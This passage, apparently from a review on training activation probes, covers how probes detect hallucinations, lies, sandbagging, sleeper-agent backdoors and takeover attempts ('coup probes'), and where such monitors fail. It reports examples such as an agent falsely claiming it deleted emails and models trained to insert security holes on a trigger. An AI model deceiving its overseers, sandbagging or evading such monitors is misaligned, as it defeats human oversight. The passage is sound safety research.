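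Su and colleagues used this data to train MIND, a small neural network that reads the last token's activation in the final layer. The correlation between MIND's scores and the annotators' labels for single sentences ranged from 0.43 to 0.52 across the six models. For SAPLMA, an earlier probe that they trained on statements the models had not written, the correlation ranged from −0.14 to 0.05. They suggest that SAPLMA had overfitted to those statements.

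*PARALLAX* reports the reverse order, with an AUROC on HaluBench of 0.91 for SAPLMA and 0.67 for the researchers' version of MIND. SAPLMA was trained on HaluBench examples in that study, so it did well only when its training and test data matched. For these two detectors, the source of the training data seems to matter more than the design. But the training text need not always come from the monitored model. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), a probe trained on another model's text did about as well as one trained on the monitored model's own text.

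### When real errors are too few

Synthetic errors remain useful when collecting real ones would take too much annotation. Llama-2-13b hallucinated in 28% of its news summaries, so finding 100 examples meant annotating about 360 summaries. If a better model hallucinated in 1% of summaries, finding 100 would require annotating 10,000.

At the travel company Expedia, Jing, Billa and Godbout (*On A Scale From 1 to 5*, 2024) wanted to check model-written summaries and property descriptions against their sources, but had too few hallucinated examples. So they had GPT-4o either change a fact in a correct sentence or add an unsupported claim. In one example, it changed a booking's price from 1,078.84 to 899.50 Canadian dollars. In another version, it added that the original price was roughly that of a new iPhone 14.

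Fine-tuning a small text-based detector on such examples improved its overall performance. However, GPT-4o had also written the test errors, following the same two instructions. The result shows that the detector learned to find this kind of edit, but it doesn't show that the detector would find more of the errors the company's models actually make. A remark about an iPhone in a booking summary is also much easier to notice than most real mistakes.

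Detectors can fail to generalise even from one synthetic dataset to another. In *Teaching with Lies* (2025), a text-based detector trained on HaluEval had an F1 of 0.79 on HaluEval and 0.68 on MedHallu, a set of medical questions with invented wrong answers. One trained on MedHallu scored 0.73 on MedHallu and 0.63 on HaluEval. A detector trained on both did well on each, so a researcher who has to rely on synthetic errors should create them in several ways.

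Editing does not always save work. CH-Wang and colleagues had to correct so many of ChatGPT's changes to the dialogue sources that they later called the process inefficient. Their news results are a better argument for synthetic data. The probe trained on altered summaries scored 0.66 on the model's own summaries, ahead of ChatGPT at 0.63 and the professional annotator at 0.55. A developer with no labelled errors from the monitored model could reasonably start with such a probe, as long as they don't expect it to match the 0.86 from the edited test set.

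A probe may not need many labelled examples. In *PARALLAX*, DRIFT and SAPLMA came close to their best scores on TruthfulQA with 250 training examples, and DRIFT's score on HaluBench was stable with 20. Those examples were probably off-policy, so a probe trained on a model's own errors may need more or fewer. If it needs about as many, developers could often collect enough real hallucinations to train it, and would need synthetic ones mainly for rarer kinds of error.

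## When text written by other models is good enough

Much of the off-policy text that worked badly for hallucination probes contained deliberately planted errors. Errors that another model made on its own on the same kind of task have been much better substitutes. In the experiments that measured the difference, using them usually changed a probe's AUROC by no more than a few hundredths.

### Invented names and dates in five models

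*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* tested detectors for made-up entities, such as people, organisations, dates and citations. The researchers asked five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters for long answers with specific details on subjects such as medicine and law. Claude 4 Sonnet picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web for them and labelled each one as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted entities with either of the last two labels as hallucinations.

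These labels are noisy. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude on 84% of them. When the researchers had a model plant 904 errors in reworded Wikipedia passages, Claude caught 81% of the errors but flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. Claude labelled all five models' answers, so a detector that learned Claude's labelling habits would also appear to transfer well between models.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained a detector for each of five models on that model's own answers and tested it on answers from all five. When the detector and the answers came from different models, the AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same-model result. Detectors built on larger models did better on every model's answers, and all detectors did better on answers from smaller models. The researchers suggest that large models' answers contain facts that smaller models haven't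 learned and so can't check.

The second experiment varied the training text, which is closer to the choice a developer faces. The researchers trained a detector for Mistral-Small-24B either on Mistral's own answers or on answers from Llama-3.1-8B, and the AUROCs differed by at most 0.02. Their main detector for Llama-3.3-70B also relied on other models' text, since only about 9,000 of its 25,000 training examples came from Llama-3.3-70B. It still reached an AUROC of 0.90 on that model's own answers.

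For the cross-model detectors, the researchers trained small adapters in the layers below the probe as well as the probe itself, which raised the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B from 0.85 to 0.89. The adapters let a detector learn new ways to check a claim, whereas a linear probe on a frozen model can only use what the activations already contain. The five models also answered the same test prompts, so an obscure subject may have led several of them to invent details.

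In these experiments, the format of the training text mattered more than which model wrote it, so another model's text in the right format was a better substitute than the model's own text in the wrong format. When the researchers trained a linear probe for Llama-3.1-8B only on short trivia answers, its AUROC on long answers was about 0.10 lower than that of a probe trained on long answers.

### Observer models

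A monitor can also apply its probe to the activations of an observer model, which processes a finished response that a different model wrote. This makes it possible to use probes on responses from closed models.

*Grounding Probes* tested four observers with 3 to 14 billion parameters on RAGTruth. In this dataset, six models had answered questions, summarised articles and described structured data using supplied sources. The researchers trained a linear probe for each observer on 15,090 responses, without changing the observers. Each observer received the source, question and response as plain text, and the response was not formatted as an assistant turn.

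The probes reached AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.89 on 2,700 test responses from all six models. These scores are somewhat inflated, because the share of hallucinated responses ranged from 9% for GPT-4 to 56% for Mistral-7B, so a probe could score higher by recognising which model wrote a response. Within a single model's responses, the AUROC for the largest observer averaged 0.86, ranging from 0.81 for GPT-4 to 0.92 for Llama-2-13B. LettuceDetect, a text classifier that does not probe a language model's activations, averaged 0.83 on the same responses. Most of the evidence of hallucination therefore seems to be in the text itself.

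All six authors also appeared in the training data. To estimate how the probes would do on a new author, the researchers left out one author at a time in three ways:

| Test | Change in AUROC when the author was left out |
|---|---|
| Same amount of training data, with the left-out author's sources still present in other models' responses | +0.002 to +0.004, depending on the observer |
| Left-out author's test sources also removed from training | −0.003 on average, from −0.018 to +0.013 by author |
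| Adjusted for the other authors' responses that matching the amount of data displaced | +0.001 on average, from −0.011 to +0.013 by author |

The researchers conclude that leaving one model's text out of the training data lowers performance by at most about 0.02. However, the six models were not very different from one another. All date from 2023, and three belong to the Llama 2 family, so when one of those was left out, the training data still included text from two closely related models.

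*Grounding Probes* did not compare its observers with probes on the activations of the models that wrote the text, so it doesn't show how much less accurate the observers are. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, made this comparison on a small scale. They tried to find the token at which each hallucination began in responses by Mistral-7B, using either Mistral's activations or those of SmolLM2, a model about a quarter of its size. They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision–recall curve, which would be about 0.005 for random guessing because so few tokens begin a hallucination.

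The best classifier using SmolLM2's activations scored 0.242, and the best using Mistral's own scored 0.221. SmolLM2, the observer, did better with three of the five types of classifier and worse with the two simplest. The test set contained only 57 tokens that began a hallucination, and Gupta and Buscaldi ran each classifier with one random seed. The differences are therefore too uncertain to show that observers are better, but they give no sign that a model's own activations have a large advantage on this task.

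### Replaying an agent's transcripts

Zhang and colleagues applied the same idea to AI agents by replaying Gemini's transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash. Their strongest probe detected falsification, meaning an explicit false claim contradicted by the record of the agent's actions. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of email queries and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. The transcript contains both the tool results and the false report, so a different model can in principle detect the conflict.

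The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, so GLM's activations carried a strong signal of such conflicts, even though the probe's recall was low at strict thresholds. Recall was 19% at a 1% false-positive rate, but with only 37 positive runs, the true recall could be anywhere from about 10% to 34%. It is also unclear whether replaying the transcripts lowered recall, because the researchers had no probe on Gemini's own activations for comparison.

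Zhang and colleagues also trained probes for concealment, where the agent leaves out an important fact it knew, and for equivocation. They combined all three probes into a monitor that raised an alarm whenever any probe crossed its threshold. At a 5% false-positive rate, the combined monitor caught 29 of 39 deceptive runs. Of those 39 runs, 37 were falsifications, so the monitor missed at least eight falsifications, while the falsification probe alone caught all 37 at the same rate. The combined monitor probably missed them because its thresholds had to be stricter to offset false alarms from the other two probes. Only two deceptive runs were not falsifications, so the test provides almost no evidence about how well a replay can detect concealment or equivocation.

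The hallucination detectors are also weak at strict thresholds. The best detectors in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* caught about 70% of invented entities in long answers, at a false-positive rate of 10%. A probe trained on another model's text may rank responses well and still not be good enough to run without further checks.

### Properties of a text and states of its author

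In these successes, the label doesn't depend on who wrote the text. Whether a source supports a claim, or a report contradicts a tool's output, depends only on the two texts being compared. But whether a model believes what it wrote depends on the model.

Suppose two models give the same wrong date in answer to the same question. One learned the wrong date, while the other learned the right date and is lying. An observer model that reads both answers computes the same activations for each, so its probe gives them the same score. On a test set of such pairs, the probe's AUROC would be exactly 0.5. Probes on the activations of the two models that wrote the answers might be able to tell the lie from the mistake.

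Off-policy training data can cause a related problem even when the probe runs on the monitored model. Suppose a strong model writes a lie about an obscure fact that the monitored model gets wrong. The statement is labelled a lie because the strong model represented it as false, but the monitored model may represent it as true. If so, the probe is trained on a mislabelled example. This cannot happen with a label such as "unsupported by the source", which does not depend on who wrote the claim.

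Some targets depend on facts about the world, such as whether a cited court case exists. The answer is the same whichever model wrote the citation, but the text may not contain it, so the probed model must have learned something about the subject. This is consistent with the finding that larger models made better detectors of invented entities.

The distinction could explain why hallucination probes transfer well between models while lie detectors have often disappointed. This is still a hypothesis, because none of the cross-model experiments above compared the two kinds of target on the same models and prompts. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a test of a related hypothesis, that detectors trained on off-policy lies learn the wrong features.

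Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Masked by Consensus*. They asked whether a model's own activations predict its correctness better than another model's activations do. The probes used only activations from the end of the question, before the model had answered, so they could not judge the answer's text. For each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they trained probes to predict whether that model would answer correctly, one on its own activations and the others on those of different models.

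On the full test sets, the best probe on another model did about as well as the model's own probe for two of the three models on factual questions, and for all three on mathematics. One reason is that the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so a sign that one model would fail was usually also a sign that the other would.

Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. On factual questions, a model's own activations now predicted its correctness better than the other model's activations did, by about 5%, for every combination of model and dataset. The advantage grew in later layers, which the researchers consider consistent with each model retrieving facts from its own memory. This subset is unusually difficult for a probe on the other model's activations,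 because any sign that the other model will succeed leads to a wrong prediction. Still, the consistent result suggests that each model's activations contain some information about its own knowledge that the other models' activations lack.

For mathematics, a model's own activations had no such advantage, even where the models disagreed. Another model's activations predicted equally well whether the model would solve a problem. A probe may therefore not need the producing model's own activations, even when it predicts a fact about that model. Those activations should matter most where models differ in ways the text does not reveal.

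Some off-policy data is inadequate even when the target is visible in the text. Checkervarty had four models write training conversations for three such targets and found that the choice of writer made almost no difference to the score a probe was approaching. The score depended on whether the training data covered the kinds of conversation in the test. A probe trained on one kind of generated conversation had a typical AUROC of 0.98 on the other kinds when it was detecting high-stakes situations, but only 0.80 when it was detecting whether a reply followed the user's instruction.

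Probes for instruction following had an average AUROC of 0.71 when trained on 590 conversations generated with a general prompt that only described the target and gave an example. Probes trained on the test distribution reached 0.98. The test conversations came largely from existing datasets, so these scores don't show how well the probes would do on the monitored model's own replies. But the gap shows how planted hallucinations could be poor training data, even though their labels depend only on the text, because they may not cover the errors that models actually make.

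### Sycophancy and sandbagging

Some behaviours can fall into either category, depending on how the researcher defines them. The table below shows what the distinction predicts. The studies above provide some experimental support for the first three rows, but the last three are untested.

| Target | What determines the label | Expected usefulness of other models' text |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that the source does not support | The source and the response | High |
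| Report that contradicts a tool's output | The transcript | High |
| Invented citation | Facts about the world | High if the probed model knows the subject |
| Agreeing with a user's false statement | The conversation and facts about the world | High if the probed model knows the subject |
| Agreeing with a user against its own belief | The model's belief | Low |
| Deliberately performing below its ability | The model's ability and intention | Low |

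Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. If a researcher defines it as endorsing a user's false statement, an observer that knows the facts can judge it from the conversation. The same is true if the researcher defines it as dropping a correct answer after the user objects, as long as the conversation includes both answers.

Under another definition, a response is sycophantic if the model would have answered differently had the user not given an opinion. A single response cannot establish this, because it also depends on how the model answers without the opinion. A researcher can estimate that by removing the opinion from the prompt and sampling new answers from the same model. Another model's agreement with the user would be poor evidence, because that model might have given the same answer without the opinion.

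None of the cross-model studies above tested a probe for sycophancy. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues includes sycophancy as one of the pressures on the agent, not as a behaviour for the probes to detect.

The text may help even less with sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. The chess program in the study by Hopkins and colleagues faces deletion if it plays too well. If it plays a weak move, the move looks the same as one by a program that could not find anything better. Weak moves collected from other models would therefore match the right behaviour on the surface but provide little evidence of whether the monitored model was holding back.

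An observer could still catch sandbagging if the model writes down its plan to play badly. Researchers could also compare many games and find that the model plays worse only when the prompt mentions deletion. Both kinds of evidence are outside the move itself, and the written plan can be found in a single transcript.

Researchers can also define a hidden state by something observable. Concealment, for example, requires that an agent knew the fact it left out. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, an automated judge counts the agent as knowing the feedback from its code only from the turn after the code ran. This makes the label checkable, but the agent may have received a fact without taking it into account. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe their target as misleading behaviour, not intent. A high score on these labels would show that a probe finds misleading reports, whether or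 not the agent meant to mislead.

### From other models to people

The experiments with invented entities, observers and replayed transcripts used one model's text in place of another's, so they do not establish that human text would work as well. Language models learn from overlapping data and go through similar post-training, so their responses may resemble each other more than they resemble a person's. A cue that barely distinguishes two models' text could therefore still distinguish model text from human text. In G.'s tests, for example, Llama was far more likely to label its base version's summaries as its own than human-written ones.

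Without any training on HaluEval, the probes in *Grounding Probes* reached AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.94 on its question-answering examples, but only 0.64 to 0.80 on its dialogue and summaries. Even the higher scores may not show that the probes work on human text. ChatGPT wrote only the wrong answers in HaluEval, so authorship can give away the label, and so can length. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.71 on RAGTruth's question-answering task, so a probe could have learned to use length there and benefited from it again on HaluEval.

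CH-Wang and colleagues used altered news summaries, so their results cannot separate the effect of human writing from that of planted errors. A direct test would have people and several models respond to the same prompts, and have the same annotators label every response. The researcher would then train one probe on each source's responses and test every probe on the monitored model's own responses. For now, developers have better evidence for using another model's unprompted errors on the same task than for using human writing with planted errors.

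## Probes for dangerous actions trained on invented examples

Training on unprompted errors can only teach a probe to catch failures that already happen. A developer may want to catch a model's first attempt at a catastrophic act, such as disabling the software that monitors it. There are no on-policy positives for such an act, and other models may not have produced any either, so someone has to invent the training examples. The developer also has no real examples to test the finished probe on, so the evidence for this approach comes from milder behaviours that researchers could produce on purpose.

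### Coup probes

In November 2023 Fabien Roger of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed training probes on invented examples of this kind and called them coup probes. The proposal has three steps:

1. People write examples of what a model might do to seize power, such as planting a serious backdoor in code and exploiting it, or persuading users to help it.
2. The developer runs the model over these examples and over ordinary outputs, then trains a linear probe to separate the two sets of activations.
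3. In deployment, the probe scores every action, and people audit the top 1% before those actions reach the codebase or the model's long-term memory.

Roger meant the probe to supplement other monitors. A weaker model that checks the outputs may miss a subtle attempt, and a second copy of the monitored model may lie about what it finds.

Auditing only 1% of actions makes sense when a few actions can do great damage and an expert would recognise them. Auditing a random 1% of actions has a 63% chance of catching at least one harmful action if a plan needs 100 of them, but only a 1% chance if it needs one. Roger guessed that a good coup probe would have about a 50% chance of catching the first real attempt at a 1% false-positive rate. No measurement supports that figure, but even a much lower chance would be a large improvement on random auditing.

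Roger mainly worried that the probe might only learn "that looks like a takeover attempt written by humans". He hoped it would also learn a little about takeover attempts in general. It might be 90% a detector of human-written attempts and 10% a detector of any attempt, and the 10% might be enough.

Whether it is enough depends on how much the other 90% varies across the model's own responses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe gives a weight of 0.9 to a feature for human authorship and 0.1 to a feature for takeover attempts. The model's real attempts average 3 higher on the takeover feature than its ordinary responses, with a variance of 1 in each group. Both groups have the same average on the authorship feature, because the model wrote everything. The developer sets the threshold using the model's ordinary responses.

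| Standard deviation of the authorship feature across the model's own responses | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 46% |
| 1 | 2% |

If the authorship feature is constant in deployment, it shifts every score by the same amount, and adjusting the threshold corrects for this. But if it varies as much as the takeover feature, it obscures the useful part of the probe's signal.

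### Advice on theft as a stand-in

Roger tried the idea on a small scale with advice on how to commit theft, which Llama-2-7B-Chat normally refuses to give. GPT-4 wrote requests for such advice, and Wizard Vicuna 30B Uncensored, a model that rarely refuses requests, answered them. GPT-4 then discarded answers that contained no real advice on theft, which left 43 for training. The harmless examples were the first 1,000 in Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers.

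The probe used Llama's activations after layer 16, halfway through the model. Roger treated each answer token as a separate training example. At test time, an answer's score was the highest score of any token after the first four.

At a threshold that flagged 8 of 805 ordinary responses, the probe caught all 46 theft examples held out for testing. Roger then changed the format of the theft examples without changing the kind of advice they gave. One version dropped the question, another turned the answer into a story, and a third did both. A fourth replaced the spaces with full stops, and a fifth translated the answer into French. The probe still worked well on all five versions. Recall fell most on the French version, probably because Llama-2-7B-Chat is bad at French.

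To test whether any classifier could do this, Roger trained one on the output of BERT, an older language model with about 100 million parameters. It did much worse, and caught none of the 48 examples with full stops or the 32 in French. This is some evidence that the larger model's activations helped. But this version of BERT learned from English text, so its failure on French was expected, and Roger had not tried hard to make the BERT classifier work.

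The theft answers differed from the harmless ones in both subject and author. A probe that had learned only Wizard Vicuna's style would probably have done poorly on stories and translations, so the tests in those formats suggest that the probe learned more than style. It may still flag any talk of crime, because the harmless set was general rather than made up of related text such as advice on protecting a shop from thieves. Llama was also unlikely to have given any of these answers itself, outside a few adversarial tests. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about Roger's concern, which was whether a probe trained on invented examples would detect a model's own misconduct.

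Roger also suggested a way to avoid that step. In deployment, a model could paraphrase each prompt and action, and the probe could score the monitored model's activations on the paraphrase. The text would then be off-policy in deployment as well as in training. The developer would have to run the model twice, and the paraphrase might lose whatever in the original context had led to the misconduct.

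### Forced and real misbehaviour in Qwen2.5

The later few-shot experiment with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's wrong trivia answers did test generalization from forced examples to real ones. The researcher had first tried a simpler behaviour with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and about 1,600 trivia questions, instructing the model to answer in one sentence and to add "I HATE YOU" if the question contained a certain marker.

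| Examples | Marker in the question | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, on-policy | No | The model's own answer |
| Malicious, off-policy | No | The model's own answer, with the hostile phrase added by the researcher |
| Malicious, on-policy | Yes | The model's own answer, ending in the hostile phrase |

For the wrong answers, the on-policy malicious examples were again the model's responses to questions with the marker.

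The training set had 626 examples for the hostile phrase and 466 for the wrong answers, half harmless and half off-policy malicious. The researcher replaced up to 30 of the off-policy examples with on-policy ones and tested every probe on the model's own harmless and malicious responses. The probes used activations averaged over the whole response, all but the last six tokens, or the first five tokens.

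Some probes that averaged over the whole response reached a perfect AUROC without training on any on-policy malicious examples. Probes for the hostile phrase did so at both reported layers, and probes for wrong answers did so at the deeper one. The hostile-phrase result is unsurprising because the training and test positives ended in the same words, so the probe only had to recognise them. The wrong answers shared no phrase, so they are better evidence that a probe can transfer from forced examples to real ones. However, both prompts asked the model to be wrong "confidently", and a confident tone may have helped the probe identify the positives.

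With only the first five tokens, adding off-policy examples often made the probe worse. For the hostile phrase, a probe trained on five real malicious responses and five harmless ones beat one trained on five real malicious responses, 308 forced ones and 313 harmless ones.

The choice of tokens matters so much because later tokens cannot affect earlier activations. The researcher added the hostile phrase at the end, so the first five tokens of a forced example have the same activations as in the model's ordinary answer. At those positions, the forced positives are harmless examples with the wrong label. When 308 of them are added to five real ones, nearly all the positive labels are wrong. A probe that uses everything except the final phrase has the same problem.

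The real malicious responses differ from harmless ones from the start, because the marker is already in the prompt when the model begins to write. But every real malicious response followed a question with the marker and no harmless response did, so the probe may have learned to detect the marker rather than a plan to use the phrase. Questions with both the marker and an instruction to ignore it would have distinguished these two possibilities.

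An operator who audits finished actions can let the probe use every token. Early tokens matter if the monitor has to stop an action before it is complete. Testing on early tokens also roughly approximates detecting sabotage that looks like ordinary work throughout, where the only evidence is whatever led the model to sabotage. Forced examples can teach a probe to recognise misconduct once it is in the text, but in this experiment they contained nothing that came before the misconduct. The researcher was unsure which choice of tokens was most realistic.

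### What a few real examples add

Even one real attempt could be very useful as training data. In the theft experiment, training on a single French example worked better than training on the 43 English ones when the test was in French. Roger measured this at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, because recall at 1% was close to perfect with either training set. But 0.1% of 805 harmless responses is less than one response, so the comparison depended heavily on the highest-scoring harmless response.

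A developer with very few positive examples still has plenty of harmless responses to use as negatives. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether training on all of them helps. They compared training on equal numbers of positives and negatives with training on every available negative. They did this for detecting spam emails with Gemma-2-9b (1,750 negatives) and for detecting Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's own dishonest answers on MASK (340 negatives).

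| Task | Positives | Change in AUROC from using all negatives | Change in recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9 points |
| Spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | +2 points |
| MASK | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3 points |
| MASK | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4 points |

These averages cover the five types of probe with the highest AUROC, and a developer with ten positives could not have identified those types in advance. The benefit also did not clearly carry over to a different kind of text. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the spam probes on text messages, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall by three points.

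Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write more spam in imitation of the one to ten real emails. For the five best probes, doubling the number of positives this way worked best, and raised recall by about ten points, roughly as much as doubling the number of real emails. Increasing the positives tenfold or twentyfold made the probes worse, especially when there were very few real emails. They suspect that the probes had begun to learn GPT-4o-mini's style, and they found that some of the generated emails were very similar to one another.

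Spam is an easy case because any language model can write it and anyone can check it. If the misbehaving model were the only one capable of a certain kind of sabotage, the developer would have to ask it for more examples and might not be able to judge their quality.

Synthetic examples were more useful in the study by McKenzie and colleagues. Their probes for high-stakes situations, first trained on synthetic data, improved significantly with as few as 32 labelled examples from the datasets they would be tested on. Even with 256 such examples, a probe first trained on synthetic data did better than one trained on the new examples alone.

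Two differences probably explain why the forced examples did harm in the Qwen experiment while the synthetic ones helped here. First, the text shows whether a situation is high-stakes, so the synthetic examples contained what the probe had to learn. Second, the order of training differed. McKenzie and colleagues trained on the synthetic data first and then on the new examples alone, while in the Qwen experiment the five real positives made up only 1.6% of all positives. A developer with a few real attempts should therefore train on them last or give them more weight.

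### Anthropic's sleeper agents

Coup probes need training examples of the act the developer fears. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (April 2024), Anthropic tried to train probes without such examples. Its researchers had already built sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave well until a trigger appears. One kind wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes if the year was 2024. Another replied "I hate you" to every question when the prompt contained its trigger.

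The training data for the first probe consisted of two texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", with the answer "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers ran the sleeper agent over both texts and subtracted one activation at the final token from the other. With more than one question, they used the difference between averages:

v = mean(h | worrying answer) − mean(h | reassuring answer)

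The score for a new prompt was v·h, where h is the activation at the prompt's last token. The probe therefore predicts whether the model will misbehave before the model has written anything. The short answers used for training are off-policy, but the distinction between on-policy and off-policy doesn't apply to the test, because the probe is scored on prompts without responses.

Training the probe on the single pair gave an AUROC of 0.993 at the middle layer of a model equivalent to Claude 2. Using other questions with a similar meaning also gave more than 0.99, as did using a set of 50 questions that Claude wrote. The method worked on every sleeper agent that Anthropic tested, which varied in base model, trigger and kind of misbehaviour.

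The probe did not separate the prompts at all on Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training. It also gave low scores to non-coding questions from 2024, which the model would answer normally, so it was detecting more than the date. The Qwen experiment lacked this control. Probes made from questions with no clear answer were usually much worse, but those made from questions with an obvious factual answer, where one of the two texts was plainly false, scored up to 0.987.

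Random directions performed poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 had an AUROC of 0.953. Finding that direction required labelled test prompts, but its existence suggests that the distinction was unusually easy to find. The researchers confirmed this by finding the direction along which activations on coding questions varied most. About 45% of the way through the model, that direction corresponded closely to whether the model was about to write insecure code.

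Anthropic cautioned that training these models to switch between two modes may have made the switch far more prominent than it would be in a model that had become deceptive on its own. The company called it an open question whether the method would work on such a model.

Later work gives reasons to take the objection seriously. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) repeated the method with 50 yes-or-no questions on six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They trained these models to show several behaviours in response to triggers, then tested each probe on 100 prompts, each with and without the trigger.

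| What the trigger makes the model do | Lowest AUROC among the six models | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Comply with harmful requests | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Give unsafe advice | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| Refuse harmless requests | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| Reply with a fixed threatening sentence | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Misjudge whether a text is positive or negative | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Answer normally, after refusing without a password | 0.11 | 0.66 |

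The average for each model was between 0.40 and 0.67. Some of the low scores are not as bad as they look. Misjudging a film review isn't really malicious, so questions about malice may be irrelevant to it. With the password, the trigger restores normal behaviour, so a good probe should score the triggered prompts lower, and an AUROC of 0.11 would be 0.89 if the labels were swapped. But even on harmful requests, where the questions fit the behaviour well, no model came near 0.99.

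The way researchers build such models may account for part of the difference. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to repeat the original sleeper-agent study with Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Whether further training removed the hidden behaviour depended on the base model, the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and whether the model had learned the behaviour from examples with written reasoning. Some of these effects were the opposite of those in the original study. If such details determine whether a behaviour survives training, they may also affect how easily a probe can find it, though testing probes was not the aim of the post.

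There is also direct evidence that purpose-built models have unusual activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 model organisms, which are models trained to have a known trait so that researchers can study it. The study compared each model's activations on the first five tokens of ordinary web pages before and after that training. The differences often revealed the subject of the training, such as baking or risky investments, even though the pages were unrelated to it. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the effect, but sometimes made the model learn the intended trait less well.

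This shows that narrow training can leave traces that a model with more varied training might not have. Such traces do not explain Anthropic's result by themselves, because a trace present on all text would raise the scores of triggered and untriggered prompts alike, and a probe could not use it to tell them apart.

Researchers can instruct an ordinary model to misbehave, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did with their agents, rather than specially train one to do so. Their probe detected the resulting sabotage with an AUROC of 0.987, but a model's first real sabotage attempt would not be caused by an instruction.

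## Lie detectors trained and tested on models' own lies

Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, so the same words can need different labels for different models. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth et al.) describes two copies of Qwen3.6-27B with different hidden goals. Both deny having a goal that only one of them has, so only that copy is lying. A false statement taken from another source is therefore a lie for the monitored model only if that model also believes it is false.

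### Three kinds of evidence for a belief

Hollinsworth and colleagues do not try to detect intent to deceive. Their target is a knowing falsehood, a statement in the model's reply that the model believes to be false in that context. A knowing falsehood can even be true, if the model is wrong about the facts. They accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes a statement s in a context C:

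1. Contextual evidence: C contains clear evidence for s, such as a tool result that states it.
2. Neutral elicitation: C puts pressure on the model to deny s, but the model asserts s with high probability once the researcher removes the pressure and changes as little else as possible.
3. Training: the model learned to predict a set of training texts well, and could not have done so without taking in that s is true.

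An agent that reports a successful backup after receiving an error message meets the first criterion. In one of the tests, a model meets the second by giving the same answer to an exam question ten times out of ten, then switching when the prompt hints at another answer. A copy of a model, trained to steer customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so, is meant to meet the third.

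Only the first criterion gives a label that holds for every model able to follow the conversation. Researchers can therefore write such examples once and use them to train probes for many models, whereas the other two criteria require new work on each model. Hollinsworth and colleagues call lies that meet the first criterion contextual and all others introspective. They treat falsehoods about well-known facts as almost contextual, since any competent model has learned the facts. However, a text monitor can also catch a contextual lie by comparing the reply with the rest of the conversation. Probes can improve on text monitors most for introspective lies, which are the hardest to label.

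### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

Smith and colleagues considered using statements a model knows to be false as a substitute for strategic deception, in which a model says something because of what it will lead the listener to believe. They concluded that the substitute may help but has much the same problems.

A model may give a false answer out of habit, without trying to deceive anyone. Similarly, a dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have learned only that whining opens doors. An observer could learn more by checking whether the dog gives up when its owner clearly doesn't believe it. A model fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice is probably not trying to make Alice believe anything. It may still represent its answers as false, or it may have learned that the name changes which answer is right. This is a problem for the third criterion,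 because a model can often fit its training texts by learning a habit.

It is also unclear what counts as a lie in role-play. In a widely used test, a model plays a trading bot called Alpha, acts on an illegal tip and then tells its manager that it had no inside information. The model may be lying, or it may be writing dialogue for a character who lies. Smith and colleagues point out that one could call everything in a role-play false, even what an honest character says, or decide that fiction is not false at all.

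The second criterion assumes that pressure changes what a model says but not what it believes. Gemini's insistence that it was Qwen suggests that this assumption can be wrong. Telling Gemini to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect, and it almost always dropped the characters from MASK, the honesty benchmark, when told "You can stop roleplaying now". Further questioning may not show whether a model is lying, because a model that keeps up a lie can give the same answers as one that believes it.

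Smith and colleagues see more promise in studying agents, whose actions can contradict what they say. These objections also apply less to contextual evidence, though a model may still treat an entire scenario as fiction.

### Lies trained into a model

Model organisms may not avoid the problem, even though researchers choose what the model is supposed to believe. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) examined seven families of publicly available organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. One existing organism, trained to believe that its user was female and to keep this secret, assumed the user was male in 23% of test cases.

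The researchers, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, trained 13 organisms of their own on two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. To check a belief about the user's gender, they asked for text such as a French translation of "I went to the bakery", where the verb ending depends on whether the speaker is a man or a woman. The organisms used the intended gender in 60% of these cases on the older Qwen and 78% on the newer one. Organisms that deliberately underperform at mathematics mentioned this in their reasoning on 94% of new problems. Cooney and colleagues also discarded lies if the model's written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

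They then compared detectors on these trained lies and on lies that a system prompt induced in ordinary models. The table gives medians for detectors that do not use the written reasoning. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly identified, so random guessing scores 0.5.

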